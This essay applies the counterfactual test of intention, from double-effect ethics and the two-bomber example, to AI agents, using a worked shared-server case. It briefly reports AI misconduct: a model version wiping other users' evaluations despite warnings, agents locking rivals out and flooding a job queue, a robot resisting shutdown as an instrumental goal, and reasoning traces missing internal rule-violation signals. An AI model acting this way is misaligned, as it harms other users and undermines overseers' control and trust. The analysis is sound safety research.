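# The counterfactual test of intention, from double-effect ethics to AI agents

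## What is the counterfactual test of intention, and why put it to an AI agent?

The counterfactual test of intention is a way to judge whether an agent that knowingly caused a harm was aiming at it or only accepted it. To apply the test, we consider whether the agent would still have acted if it had believed that the harm would not occur. If not, the harm was probably part of its plan; otherwise it was probably a side effect. Philosophers developed the test while arguing about bombing, surgery and self-defence, and computer scientists have since adapted it to artificial agents.

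An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by issuing commands to real computers. Suppose one has to finish a computing job by morning on a server it shares with several people. Their unfinished results are stored only in the server's memory, and the agent has read a notice about this. It restarts the server, which wipes the memory. The other users lose days of work, and the agent's job finishes on time. Did the agent need that loss, or merely accept it?

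We can't tell from the record of commands whether the agent intended to wipe the other users' results, because two different situations would leave the same record. In the full-memory version, the results take up nearly all the memory, and the agent's job won't fit until they are gone. In the stuck-program version, there is plenty of memory, but a frozen program is blocking the job and only a restart will clear it. The restart also wipes the results, but the job would have run just as well if they had survived. In both versions, the agent gives the same command, the same results are lost, and the agent is equally certain that they will be.

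Something similar has happened. Anthropic described it in the April 2026 system card (safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation on a server. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model did this in a way that took down all similar evaluations for every user. Anthropic called the act reckless, but added in a footnote that it uses the word loosely and does not generally mean to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning.

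A harm is an *end* when the agent wants it for itself, and a *means* when the agent wants it because it brings about something else. It is a *side effect* when the agent foresees it but doesn't act because of it. An agent *intends* a harm when the harm is an end or a means. For an agent bent on sabotage, the loss of the results would be an end. The loss is a means in the full-memory version and a side effect in the stuck-program version. If the agent didn't know anyone else was using the server, the loss would be an accident.

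In everyday usage, "means" is a looser term. Anthropic was fairly confident that its model's severe incidents were attempts to solve a user's task "by unwanted means", and not to pursue an unrelated hidden goal. "Means" there covers the whole method. Whether losing the other evaluations helped the model solve the task is a separate question, though it is hard to see from Anthropic's description how it could have.

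### Double effect and the two bombers

The distinction between means and side effects matters most to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even where causing the same harm as a means to the same good would not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who was writing about self-defence. Augustine had earlier condemned killing to save one's own life as a product of excessive self-love. Aquinas replied that one act may have two effects, "only one of which is intended". The defender saves his own life and also kills the attacker. He does nothing unlawful if he intends only to save himself and uses no more force than he needs.

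Later Catholic writers turned this into a set of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949, a person may perform an act that he expects to have both a good and a bad effect if all of the following hold:

1. The act is in itself good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
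4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Many writers add a duty to keep the harm as small as possible. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that agents must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to do so.

Restarting a server is morally indifferent in itself, so both versions of the shared-server case meet Mangan's first condition. The full-memory version then fails because the good effect comes about through the bad one. The stuck-program version avoids that problem but may well fail on proportion, because a job due by morning is a poor reason for destroying days of other people's work. It also fails the duty to minimise harm if the agent could have sent a message asking everyone to save. Causing a harm is therefore not permissible just because the harm was a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example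 of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor is not excused even if he intended only to relieve the pain.

The standard illustration compares two wartime bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while a tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory knowing that the raid will kill civilians nearby. In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) insisted on removing every other difference between them, so each raid kills ten thousand people and each bomber is equally sure that it will. Both bombers foresee the deaths, and neither wants them for their own sake.

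Bennett separated the two bombers by asking each whether he would have been less likely to carry out the raid had he believed that no civilians would die. The terror bomber must answer yes, because without deaths he would have expected no fall in morale, which was his only reason for flying. The tactical bomber answers no, because the factory would still have been destroyed. These answers hold on only one of the three readings of the question that Bennett distinguished, which differ in how many of the bomber's other beliefs change along with the one about the deaths. The question gives matching results for the software agent. Had the agent believed that the other users' results would stay in memory through a restart, it would have had no reason to restart in the full-memory version, but the same reason as before in the stuck-program version.

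A test for intention is useful because disapproval affects people's judgements of what someone intended. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggest that people are readier to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they think the result was wrong. For example, one person might divert a runaway trolley away from five workmen and onto a track with one, while another might divert it onto that track to spare a rare wildflower. Neither plan depends on the workman's death, so someone who says that only the flower-lover intended it is probably reporting a moral verdict. A user who has just lost days of work to a software agent is similarly poorly placed to judge its aims.

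### Foresight, desire and motive

Intention requires foresight, but foresight is not enough. Both bombers foresee the deaths and would rather cause them than call off the raid, a preference that Bennett thought already needs a pretty good excuse. The difference between foresight and intention matters for interpreting evidence about AI systems. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal activity, examined cases where Claude Mythos Preview did something unwanted. They regularly found representations of rule violation and security risk active during the act, sometimes when the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. This is good evidence about what the model registered while acting, but it doesn't show whether the violation was any part of why the model acted.

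Criminal law can treat a harm as intended even when it was not the person's aim. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a man who plants a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He needs the plane destroyed, but the deaths of the passengers and crew earn him nothing, so two formal counterfactual accounts of intent do not class the deaths as directly intended. Few people would accept that as a reason to acquit him of murder, and the law has a second category, oblique intent, for harms that were not the aim of an act but were its natural consequence. Ashton extended both accounts to include it. "Intent" in a legal judgment may therefore cover harms that count as side effects under double effect.

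Desiring a harm is also different from intending it. Bennett showed that we explain little about the two bombers by saying that the terror bomber wants the civilian deaths and the tactical bomber does not. Both have reason to be glad when they hear that many civilians have died, the terror bomber because of what will follow from the deaths, and the tactical bomber because they are evidence that his bombs went off over the factory and not in open country. Both would also be happy to get their results without killing anyone, if they knew how. An agent can even desire a harm and cause it without intending to cause it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses an old philosophers' example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted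 his uncle dead and killed him, but he had no idea who the pedestrian was and did not run him down in order to kill his uncle.

Motive is what the agent is ultimately after. Both bombers may have the same motive, to win the war, and the software agent has the same motive in both versions of its case, to finish the job. When people excuse a harm, they often treat the motive as if it were the intention. A man who kills an enemy he suspects of plotting against him can say that he only wanted to be safe. That may have been his motive, but he still intended the killing as a means to it. Regretting a harm does not make it unintended. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient may be sorry about the disability and still have removed the leg on purpose.

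### Intention in a machine

The test can be applied to an AI system without first deciding whether the system is conscious. In the account of intention behind the test, which Bennett took from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, what people intend depends on which of their beliefs explain what they do. For an AI system, the question is which of the effects it expected explain why it chose this action over the others open to it. Someone can investigate that just as they can ask what a chess program's sacrifice was for. Plenty of AI researchers nevertheless avoid the word "intention" because it may seem to presuppose a mind. Ward and colleagues cite one group studying manipulation that wrote only that a system behaves "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, and another that defined lying by language models without mentioning intent.

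Ward and colleagues, at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, built their formal definition along these lines. They define the intention with which an agent acts, as distinct from plans for the future and questions about mental states in general. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob knew this would happen, but he set the fire to get the money, not to destroy the car. The definition depends on how an agent's choice would change if its situation changed, so observers can check it against behaviour. Ward and colleagues applied it both to language models and to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. A companion to Ashton's paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), holds that a theory of intention in AI should ideally be fairly neutral about the type of AI, so long as the system meets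 certain basic requirements.

*Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) points out that an investigator could identify every effect of an action and still have no information about which of them was the reason for it. For example, someone could know everything the restart did to the server and still not know what the restart was for. Some readers will feel that an intention must belong to someone. They may be right that "intention" is the wrong word here, but we would still need to explain which effect was the reason for the action.

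### What turns on the answer

The test matters in practice because it bears on what the agent will do next and what would stop it. Suppose the administrators reconfigure the server to save the contents of memory before a restart and reload them afterwards. In the stuck-program version, the restart clears the frozen program, the agent's job runs and nobody loses anything. In the full-memory version, the restored results fill the memory again, so the agent still cannot run its job and now has a reason to try something else, such as shutting down the other users' programs or deleting the saved copies. Adding memory would help in that case, as would giving the agent a way to report that it cannot meet the deadline. Another safeguard around the results might only be one more obstacle for the agent to get past.

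Bennett described the same pattern in his bombers. If the terror bomber sees that a victim has survived, he has reason to drop another bomb, whereas the tactical bomber may rejoice at seeing a survivor climb out of the factory rubble. Bennett doubted that this makes the terror bomber the worse man, but that is a separate dispute. The prediction about their behaviour holds whenever the first attempt might not cause the harm.

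AI safety researchers use the term *instrumental goals* for things an agent pursues because they serve its final goal. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It needs beans and a working espresso machine, and it needs to stay on until it delivers the coffee, so it resists being switched off. On their definition, the robot intends this resistance, as it intends every other necessary step, even though nobody gave it a goal of resisting people. This is why safety researchers worry about harms that serve as means, even when the final goal is harmless.

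Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) come close to a real pair of this kind. In one, three agents were each told to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. They stopped one another's programs and locked one another out so that their own version would survive. In the other, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and flooded it with automatic requests to get their own jobs through; one run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic did not put the counterfactual test to either group, but the tasks make the likely answers fairly plain. An agent fighting over the software would have gained nothing from an attack that left its rivals running, whereas an agent in the queue would have been better off if its requests had obstructed nobody. The two problems therefore need different remedies.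 A shared protocol or a cap on requests could fix the queue with little disadvantage to anyone, while the agents with incompatible instructions needed somebody to resolve the conflict, and in some runs they did call a truce and ask for a human.

An assessment of what AI systems might do should cover both intended harm and harm that is a side effect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) complained that the threat model for misaligned AI in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concentrates on intentional harm and neglects an AI that pursues its own ends "in ways that require incidental harm". That phrase could describe either the full-memory or the stuck-program version. The harm is a means, and so intended, if the AI's ends require the harm itself, but it is a side effect if they require only an act that also causes it.

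## What exactly are we supposed to imagine away?

In the counterfactual test, we ask a bomber to suppose that he had expected no civilian deaths. He can't change that belief alone, because some of his other beliefs depend on it. He has to stop believing that ten thousand people will die, but it is less clear whether he also has to stop believing that enemy morale will collapse or that the factory will burn. The three readings Bennett distinguished differ on which of these beliefs the bomber has to give up.

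### Bennett's three readings

On the first reading, the bomber changes only his belief about the civilian deaths and whatever logically follows from it. The terror bomber still believes that his raid will lower morale, and the tactical bomber still believes that his will destroy the factory. Each expects to get what he wants, so both go ahead. But unless the terror bomber has also changed his views about how morale works, he now believes that nobody will die, that morale will fall, and that morale can't fall unless people die.

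The second reading removes the oddity by letting each bomber draw every conclusion that his causal beliefs support. The terror bomber now infers that morale will hold, and he calls off the raid. Unfortunately, the tactical bomber calls off his raid too. He is sure that he can't destroy the factory without killing the people around it, so he reasons back from effect to cause and concludes that if nobody will die, the factory will survive.

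On the third reading, the bomber revises only his beliefs about what the deaths would have caused. Bennett calls these inferences "causally downstream". The terror bomber stays at home because he no longer expects morale to fall, which the deaths would have brought about. The tactical bomber still flies, since the deaths play no part in causing the factory's destruction and he still expects it to happen.

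Bennett was satisfied that, on this reading, it is clear and true that one man intends the deaths and the other doesn't. He did not equate an intention with a disposition to answer the question in a certain way, and he called even the match between the two an approximation. He also couldn't see why the difference between the men should matter morally. It plainly matters whether a harm is upstream or downstream of a person's own conduct: nobody blames a surgeon for the wound he is stitching up, as they would if he were causing it. But both bombers cause the deaths. They differ only in whether the thing they want lies downstream of the deaths, and Bennett found no moral weight in that. His doubt is a problem for the doctrine of double effect, but it is not a reason to think that the test misidentifies what either man intends.

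Some objections to the test depend on the first reading. *It's Not the Thought that Counts* (Markoč 2016) discusses a popular one, in which the enemy loses heart and the war ends but, by a miracle, no civilian has died. The terror bomber would be delighted and would not go back to kill anyone, so the test seems to imply that he never intended the deaths. Markoč replies that the objection confuses a bomber who intends to kill civilians with one who intends to use them harmlessly, or who doesn't care which happens. He admits that his reply relies on a controversial assumption, that anyone who intends a means is drawn to it by more than its usefulness. Bennett's distinction provides a simpler answer. The objector removes the deaths but keeps the fall in morale, whereas the third reading removes both, so the terror bomber would have no reason to be delighted.

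The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci has a different argument that the test can't tell means from side effects. Tully (2015), reviewing Di Nucci's book *Ethics Without Intention*, quotes him as saying that neither has value in itself and that both are valuable only for what they help to achieve. This is true of means, but a side effect, as such, doesn't help the agent achieve anything. The third reading captures this difference because it shows whether something the agent wants would disappear along with the harm.

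### Changing one thing in a causal model

The third reading corresponds to a standard operation on causal models. A causal model consists of variables and equations that define how each variable depends on others. Let B be 1 if the bomber drops his bombs and 0 if he doesn't, and define D, M and F similarly for civilian deaths, a fall in morale and the destruction of the factory. The terror bomber believes that the bombs kill people (D = B) and that the deaths lower morale (M = D). The tactical bomber believes that the bombs, if they work, destroy the factory (F = B) and that its destruction kills people (D = F).

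In the definition Ward and colleagues use, an intervention replaces the equation for a variable with a new one. To take away the deaths, we cross out the equation for D, write D = 0 and leave every other equation alone. Suppose each bomber values his result at 10 and the raid itself at −4. The table gives the net value of dropping the bombs under each reading.

| | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
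|---|---|---|
| What he actually expects | D = 1, M = 1; value 6 | F = 1, D = 1; value 6 |
| First reading | D = 0, M = 1; value 6 | F = 1, D = 0; value 6 |
| Second reading | D = 0, M = 0; value −4 | F = 0, D = 0; value −4 |
| Third reading | D = 0, M = 0; value −4 | F = 1, D = 0; value 6 |

Setting only D to 0 produces the last row. To get the first reading for the terror bomber, we would also have to hold M at 1, overriding its equation.

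The second reading also has a counterpart, which philosophers call backtracking. To backtrack, we keep all the equations and suppose that the background conditions were different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave the first general formal account of this within causal models. In its example, X is 1, Y is X + 1 and Z is X + Y − 1, so Y and Z are both 2. If we intervene to make Y equal 3, X stays at 1 because it is upstream, and Z rises to 3. If we backtrack, something upstream must have changed for Y to be 3, and we have to decide what. If X had been 2, Z would be 4. If the number added to X had been 2, Z would be 3. If X and the added number had each been 0.5 higher, Z would be 3.5.

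Backtracking can therefore give several answers where an intervention gives one. Bennett's second reading doesn't show this, because Bennett made the tactical bomber certain that the factory can't be destroyed without killing the people nearby. Suppose instead that those people might all be out of town that day. The tactical bomber could then explain the absence of deaths by imagining empty houses, in which case he flies, or faulty bombs, in which case he doesn't. His answer would depend on which explanation he thought of first.

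This matters to anyone who asks the question in ordinary words. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people switch between the two kinds of counterfactual depending on the context. Suppose someone asks the agent in the shared-server case what it would have done if the other users' results were not going to disappear. In the stuck-program version, the agent might take this to mean that the restart would fail, and answer that it would not have restarted the server. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that the agent needed the loss. It would be safer to ask what the agent would have done if the restart worked as usual but the server had saved the contents of memory beforehand.

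Markoč addresses the same difficulty by assuming that the agent knows all the relevant facts. He describes a bomber whose target, a factory, lies under thick cloud, so the only sign of success the bomber can see is dead civilians. The bomber may refuse to turn for home until he sees bodies, but it doesn't follow that he intends to kill anyone, because he would have achieved his aim if he knew that the factory was gone and nobody had died. Markoč concedes that agents rarely have so much information. An intervention requires less information, since the agent only has to believe that something will prevent the harm without interfering with anything upstream of it.

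But the agent has to believe this. Ward and colleagues note that a causal model can represent either the world or an agent's picture of the world, and that intention normally depends on the agent's picture. If the administrators arrange for the server to save everyone's results, the loss will no longer occur, but an agent that hasn't heard about the arrangement will choose exactly as before, so we can't infer from its choice whether it wanted the results gone.

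### How much difference must the harm make?

Even with the third reading settled, we still have to choose what counts as a positive result. The simplest version of the test treats a harm as intended if the agent would not have acted without it. This gives the wrong result when an agent has more than one reason for acting.

Suppose a frozen program is blocking the software agent's job, and the other users' results are also taking up memory that would help the job finish sooner. Finishing the job is worth 10 to the agent, the extra speed is worth 3, and the restart loses time worth 2. Restarting is worth 10 + 3 − 2 = 11, against 0 for doing nothing. If the results were going to survive the restart, the agent wouldn't gain the extra speed, but restarting would still be worth 8, so it would still restart. On the simplest version of the test, losing the results was therefore only a side effect.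 But the agent wiped them partly to get the memory, and that part of its plan would have failed if they had survived.

Kamm's (2025) wording in *Intention and Genocide* avoids this mistake. On her version, an agent intended an outcome if its absence would have given the agent "at least some reason" not to act, or to switch to an act that would produce the outcome. She warns that an agent may have intended the harm even if it would still have acted without it, because its other reasons may be enough to support the act. In her example, a state is about to bomb enemy combatants and expects to harm civilians as well, but then learns that the civilians will not be harmed. If this gives the state a reason to call off the attack, or to choose an equally useful military target where civilians would be harmed, it intended to harm civilians.

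Kamm was writing about the Genocide Convention, which requires an intention to destroy a group in whole or in part but doesn't require it to be the only intention. A government can have a real military purpose and a genocidal one at the same time, so it can't clear itself merely by showing that it would have fought the same battle anyway.

In the server case, losing the extra speed makes restarting worth 3 points less, which is some reason not to do it. Kamm's second clause, about switching, reveals this reason. Suppose that an ordinary restart would preserve everyone's results, while cutting the power would clear the frozen program just as well, with the same drawbacks, but wipe the results. The restart is worth 8 to our agent and cutting the power is worth 11, so it cuts the power. An agent that valued only clearing the frozen program would value both at 8 and have no reason to prefer cutting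 the power.

Removing a single benefit can even make it look as if the agent acted for no reason. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. None of these would be enough on its own. Suppose her donation costs 10 and each benefit is worth 6. If we take away any one benefit, the other two are still worth 12, so she still donates. On the simplest version of the test, she therefore intends none of them, although they are her only reasons. On Kamm's version, she intends all three, but not to receive the charity's newsletter, which arrives whether she wants it or not. Ward and colleagues get the same result by asking instead whether keeping her money would be just as good for Alice if that, too, were guaranteed to bring her a set of these benefits.

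Bennett asked whether the bomber would have been "less likely" to act, which falls between the two wordings. His version works well for a nearly undecided agent, but the probability may barely change if the agent's other reasons are strong. Economists and computer scientists often model noisy choice by setting the probability of acting at 1/(1 + e^−v), where v is the advantage of acting over not acting. For our agent, v falls from 11 to 8 when the results will survive, and the probability of a restart falls from 99.998% to 99.97%. A thousand trials under each condition would probably show no difference. If finishing the job had been worth 2 instead of 10, with the extra memory still worth 3, v would have fallen from 3 to 0, and the probability from 95% to 50%.

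Kamm's wording is the best of the three for deciding what an agent intended, but it needs Bennett's third reading even more than the others do. If the tactical bomber hears that nobody will die, he has some reason to suspect that his bombs won't work, and therefore to stay at home. Unless we exclude such inferences from an effect back to its causes, the test will count him as intending the deaths. Kamm thinks her version can still produce a false positive when an agent acts because a harm will happen but not in order to bring it about.

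### Finding out what the reasons were

A drawback of Kamm's wording is that reasons are much harder to observe than acts. She notes that outsiders rarely have access to a state's reasons apart from their effect on what it does, so a reason that was outweighed may leave no trace. If a state repeatedly passes over operations that are unlikely to destroy an ethnic group and chooses others that are likely to, without any military advantage, that pattern is evidence of a second aim. Records of deliberation can also help. If someone argued against an operation because it had little chance of destroying the group, and the others answered with weightier military reasons and a reminder that it still might, the minutes would show an aim that isn't apparent from the final decision.

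Extra motives make the evidence harder to interpret. Kamm imagines a state that carries out militarily useless bombings which destroy part of an ethnic group. The obvious explanation seems to be that the state wanted to destroy the group. But the bombings may also have prolonged the war and kept the state's leader in power. Once we know that he wanted this, we have another explanation.

An experimenter can create the series of choices instead of waiting for one. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* proposes randomly dividing athletes into two groups, barring one from competitions and comparing how much each group trains. If the barred athletes train less, medals were among their reasons for training. The paper also treats an unchanged amount of training as evidence that medals were not a reason. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who trains for both health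 and medals may train just as hard for health alone. A more revealing test would offer the athletes two sports that are equally good for their health, only one of which awards medals.

An AI agent is in some ways easier to study than a state, since we can give it the same choice hundreds of times, changing one detail. We can also read its written reasoning, which is something like the minutes of a meeting. A reason that appears there is worth taking seriously, but the absence of a reason is weaker evidence, because Anthropic's researchers found internal representations of rule violation that did not clearly appear in the written reasoning.

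### Di Nucci's objection

All of this assumes that we know what each bomber believes and what else he could have done. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci argues that this information is missing from the standard stories. In a version by the philosopher Michael Bratman, the terror bomber attacks a school, while the strategic bomber attacks a munitions plant next to a school. Bratman later remarks that the two have different options, and that the strategic bomber might also bomb a school if he had no other way to hurt the enemy.

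The pilots' beliefs are no clearer. Each may or may not believe that killing children will weaken the enemy, and may or may not believe that destroying munitions will, which makes sixteen combinations. To be rational, the terror bomber must believe the first and the strategic bomber must believe the second, which leaves four. In one of these, both pilots believe both things, and both also know that they can't destroy the school without the plant, or the plant without the school. Di Nucci wonders how their intentions could differ when they have the same goal and the same beliefs. If one of them chose to kill children when destroying munitions would have worked just as well, Di Nucci thinks the fault lies in that choice, and double effect adds nothing.

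The cleanest of the other three combinations is the one in which each pilot believes only in his own method. Here Di Nucci objects that the strategic bomber might have attacked the school if he had shared the terror bomber's beliefs, which leaves no obvious moral difference between the two men.

This second complaint doesn't damage the test. When each pilot believes only in his own method, the third reading separates them. What the strategic bomber would have done with someone else's beliefs is a different counterfactual. It shows what he is willing to do, but the test is about why he did what he did.

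The case where both pilots have the same beliefs is harder. If we take away the deaths, the terror bomber still expects to destroy the munitions, which he thinks will weaken the enemy, so he may well fly anyway. Kamm's wording helps only if "some reason" means a reason the pilot was acting on. Both pilots believe that dead children would weaken the enemy, so both could see an advantage in the deaths, but only the terror bomber was acting to gain it.

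The best reply comes from Bratman's account of what intentions do. The terror bomber has to work out which bombs and what time of day will kill the children. He has to reject a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate them, and if he learns in mid-air that they have moved to another school, he will try to follow them. The strategic bomber does none of this. Di Nucci concedes that these differences remain however we fill the gaps in the story. They remain even if the munitions lie underneath the school, so that the bombs hit the children first. The strategic bomber then needs bombs that penetrate deep enough, but he still doesn't need anyone to die. Di Nucci also objects that the same kind of planning may not require death itself even when someone uses a victim's body as a means, which is a version of the closeness problem.

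The reply is weaker if the terror bomber thought both methods were equally good and chose between them by tossing a coin. If the children moved away and the munitions stayed, he would have little reason to chase the children. There may be no deeper difference between the two pilots for the test to detect.

Di Nucci is right that a pilot who kills only as a side effect may be just as ready to kill as a means, and the same is true of the software agent. If the test showed that the agent did not need the loss in the stuck-program version, we would know why it restarted the server that night. To learn whether it would spare the other users' results when they were in its way, we would have to run it in the full-memory version.

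## Is "the harm would not happen" the same test as "the harm is no longer needed"?

So far, the counterfactual test has meant removing the harm, so that nobody dies in the raid or everyone's results survive the restart. An investigator could instead make the harm happen regardless of what the agent does, or give the agent whatever it stood to gain from the harm. All three can sound like ways of asking whether the agent "needed" the harm, but they are different tests, and an agent that carries on in one may stop in another.

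### Three ways to change the case

In the *removal version* of the test, the act no longer causes the harm. On the shared server, saving and reloading everyone's results would achieve this. In the *guarantee version*, the harm happens whatever the agent does. For example, an automatic clean-up will delete the other users' results at midnight, whether or not anyone restarts the server. In the *redundancy version*, the act would still cause the harm, but the agent's goal no longer depends on it. For example, the administrators install more memory, so the job fits alongside the other users' results, but a restart would still wipe them.

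The removal version has a counterpart in legal philosophy, R. A. Duff's "test of failure", which Ashton and Franklin (2025) quote in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*. On this test, people intend an effect if, when they act, they would consider the action a failure without it. This wording handles Bennett's tactical bomber well, because an undamaged factory would make his raid a failure, while survivors would only be a sign that it had failed.

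Ward and colleagues built their formal definition of intention on the guarantee version. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies that definition by asking whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been certain to occur regardless. If so, the agent caused it intentionally. In Ward and colleagues' example, a woman waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway.

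Some definitions cover both versions. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes, as a first approximation, that someone intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his act made no difference to whether it occurred. In one of its examples, a man plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. The bomb would make no difference to whether Rufus died if Rufus were wearing a bomb-proof vest (the removal version) or were about to die of a heart attack (the guarantee version).

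The two tests give the same result in this case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set the value of Rufus's death to the bomber at 100 and the value of going to jail at −200. If planting the bomb carries a one-in-ten risk of jail, that risk lowers the expected value by 20, so planting it is ordinarily worth 80. If Rufus is wearing the vest, planting it is worth −20, against 0 for staying at home. If Rufus is about to have a heart attack, planting it is still worth 80, but staying at home is worth 100. He stays at home either way. Sibella's death is worth nothing to him, so he would still plant the bomb if she were wearing a vest or about to have a heart attack.

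As in the removal version, the agent has to know about the change. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which Jones poisons Smith's drink. Jones doesn't know that a third man, Black, is watching and would have persuaded him to shoot Smith if he had not used the poison. Smith was going to die in any case, but Jones thought the death depended on him, so his going ahead doesn't show that the death was unintended.

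### Working through three agents

Suppose that finishing the job by morning is worth 10 to the software agent and that restarting the server carries a penalty of 1. If the agent waits, the job has a one-in-five chance of finishing, because the other users might clear out their results in time or the frozen program might recover by itself. Waiting is worth 10 × 1/5 = 2. The agent restarts the server or waits, whichever is worth more.

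The *means agent* is in the full-memory version of the case, where its job can't run until the other users' results are gone. Restarting is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so it restarts. The three changes have these effects:

- **Removal:** The restart brings the results straight back and leaves the memory as full as before. The job has only its old one-in-five chance, so restarting is worth 2 − 1 = 1, against 2 for waiting. The agent stops.
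- **Guarantee:** The midnight clean-up will free the memory in time for the job to finish. Waiting is worth 10 and restarting is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The agent stops.
- **Redundancy:** The job fits in the new memory, so leaving the server alone is worth 10 and restarting is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The agent stops.

The *side-effect agent* is in the stuck-program version, where only the frozen program is blocking its job. Restarting is again worth 9, and waiting is worth 2.

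- **Removal:** The restart clears the frozen program and everyone's results survive. Restarting is worth 10 − 1 = 9, against 2 for waiting. The agent continues.
- **Guarantee:** The clean-up deletes the results but leaves the frozen program where it is. Waiting is worth 2 and restarting is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The agent continues.
- **Redundancy:** More memory doesn't unfreeze the program. Waiting is worth 2 and restarting is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The agent continues.

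The *end agent* is a saboteur. It values the other users' loss at 10 and the job at 0, so restarting is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and waiting is worth 0.

- **Removal:** A restart would destroy nothing, so it is worth 0 − 1 = −1, against 0 for waiting. The agent stops.
- **Guarantee:** The clean-up will do the damage for free. Waiting is worth 10 and restarting is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The agent stops.
- **Redundancy:** The saboteur has no use for more memory. Restarting is still worth 10 − 1 = 9, against 0 for waiting. The agent continues.

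The table collects these predictions. It follows from the invented numbers above and does not come from any published study.

| Role of the loss | Removal version | Guarantee version | Redundancy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | stops | stops | continues |
| Means | stops | stops | stops |
| Side effect | continues | continues | continues |

The removal and guarantee columns are identical, so an investigator who ran both would learn no more than from one of them. Either will separate a side effect from an intended harm, but neither will show whether the agent wanted the harm for itself or for what it would bring. The redundancy version picks out the means agent and can't tell the saboteur from the side-effect agent. Under ideal conditions, then, the removal and redundancy versions together identify all three roles. An agent that stops in both was using the loss as a means, one that continues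 in both was causing it as a side effect, and one that stops only in the removal version wanted the loss for itself. (Kamm's false positive, an agent that acts because a harm will happen but not in order to bring it about, would need a fourth row.)

The guarantee version could replace the removal version in that pair, but it is less reliable with some saboteurs. The saboteur in the table only wants the results gone. A vengeful one might want to destroy them itself, and would then restart the server before the midnight clean-up could delete them. It would continue in the guarantee version even though the loss was its aim.

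Each "stops" in the table rests on a margin of only 1 point, and real agents don't always choose the better option. Under the noisy-choice model used earlier, an agent that is 1 point better off waiting will still restart 27% of the time, while an agent marked "continues" will restart more than 99.9% of the time. A single restart in the redundancy version is therefore weak evidence that the agent is not a means agent. Five restarts in five runs would be stronger evidence, because a means agent would produce them in only about one of every 700 sets of five.

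If restarting carried no penalty, the means agent would have no preference between restarting and leaving the server alone in the redundancy version. Testers therefore need an act that the agent would rather avoid. This is easier if the agent gives weight to the other users' loss. Suppose a means agent counts that loss as −4. It still restarts in the original case, because 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 is more than 2. In the redundancy version, where it already has enough memory, restarting is worth 5 and leaving the server alone is worth 10, so the probability of a restart falls to 0.7%.

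### When removal and guarantee disagree

The first two columns match because the loss does only one thing for each agent. If the job instead needs both the memory and the removal of the frozen program, a restart is worth 9 because it provides both, and waiting is worth 2. In the removal version, the restart clears the program but the memory stays full, so restarting is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and the agent stops. In the guarantee version, the clean-up frees the memory but the program stays frozen, so waiting is still worth 2, restarting still 9, and the agent continues.

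The removal version gives the right answer here, because the agent was plainly counting on the loss. Kamm's more sensitive wording, which tests for "some reason" not to act, doesn't fix the guarantee version. Scheduling the clean-up leaves the restart's advantage over waiting unchanged, so the agent has no new reason to hold back. Guaranteeing both effects together does help, because it makes the restart pointless. Ward and colleagues take this approach with the woman who gives to charity for several reasons at once.

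The versions disagree in the opposite direction if either effect would be enough. Suppose the frozen program and the other users' results each take up so much memory that clearing either one would make room for the job. In the removal version, the restart still makes enough room by clearing the program, so the agent still chooses it, with 9 against 2. In the guarantee version, the clean-up makes enough room without a restart, so the agent no longer chooses the restart, with 9 against 10. It is harder to say which answer is right, because the loss would have given the agent all it wanted, but the agent could also have done without it. Whether the agent intended the loss depends on which effect it was relying on, and it may not have been relying on one more than the other, like the pilot who tosses a coin between two equally good methods.

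### Unnecessary for what?

The result of the redundancy version depends on what the tester supplies. New memory replaces the one thing the loss would have contributed. A simpler test might be to run the agent's job on another machine, give the agent the finished output and see whether it still restarts the server. This also makes the loss unnecessary, because the agent no longer needs anything.

But the side-effect agent now stops as well. Its job is done, so leaving the server alone is worth 10 and restarting it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The means agent stops for the same reason. Only the saboteur still restarts the server, because restarting is worth 9 to it and leaving the server alone is worth 0. The side-effect agent stops because the restart has become pointless, and the loss was only a consequence of the restart. But a tester who saw the agent stop as soon as the loss became unnecessary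 might wrongly conclude that the loss had been a means.

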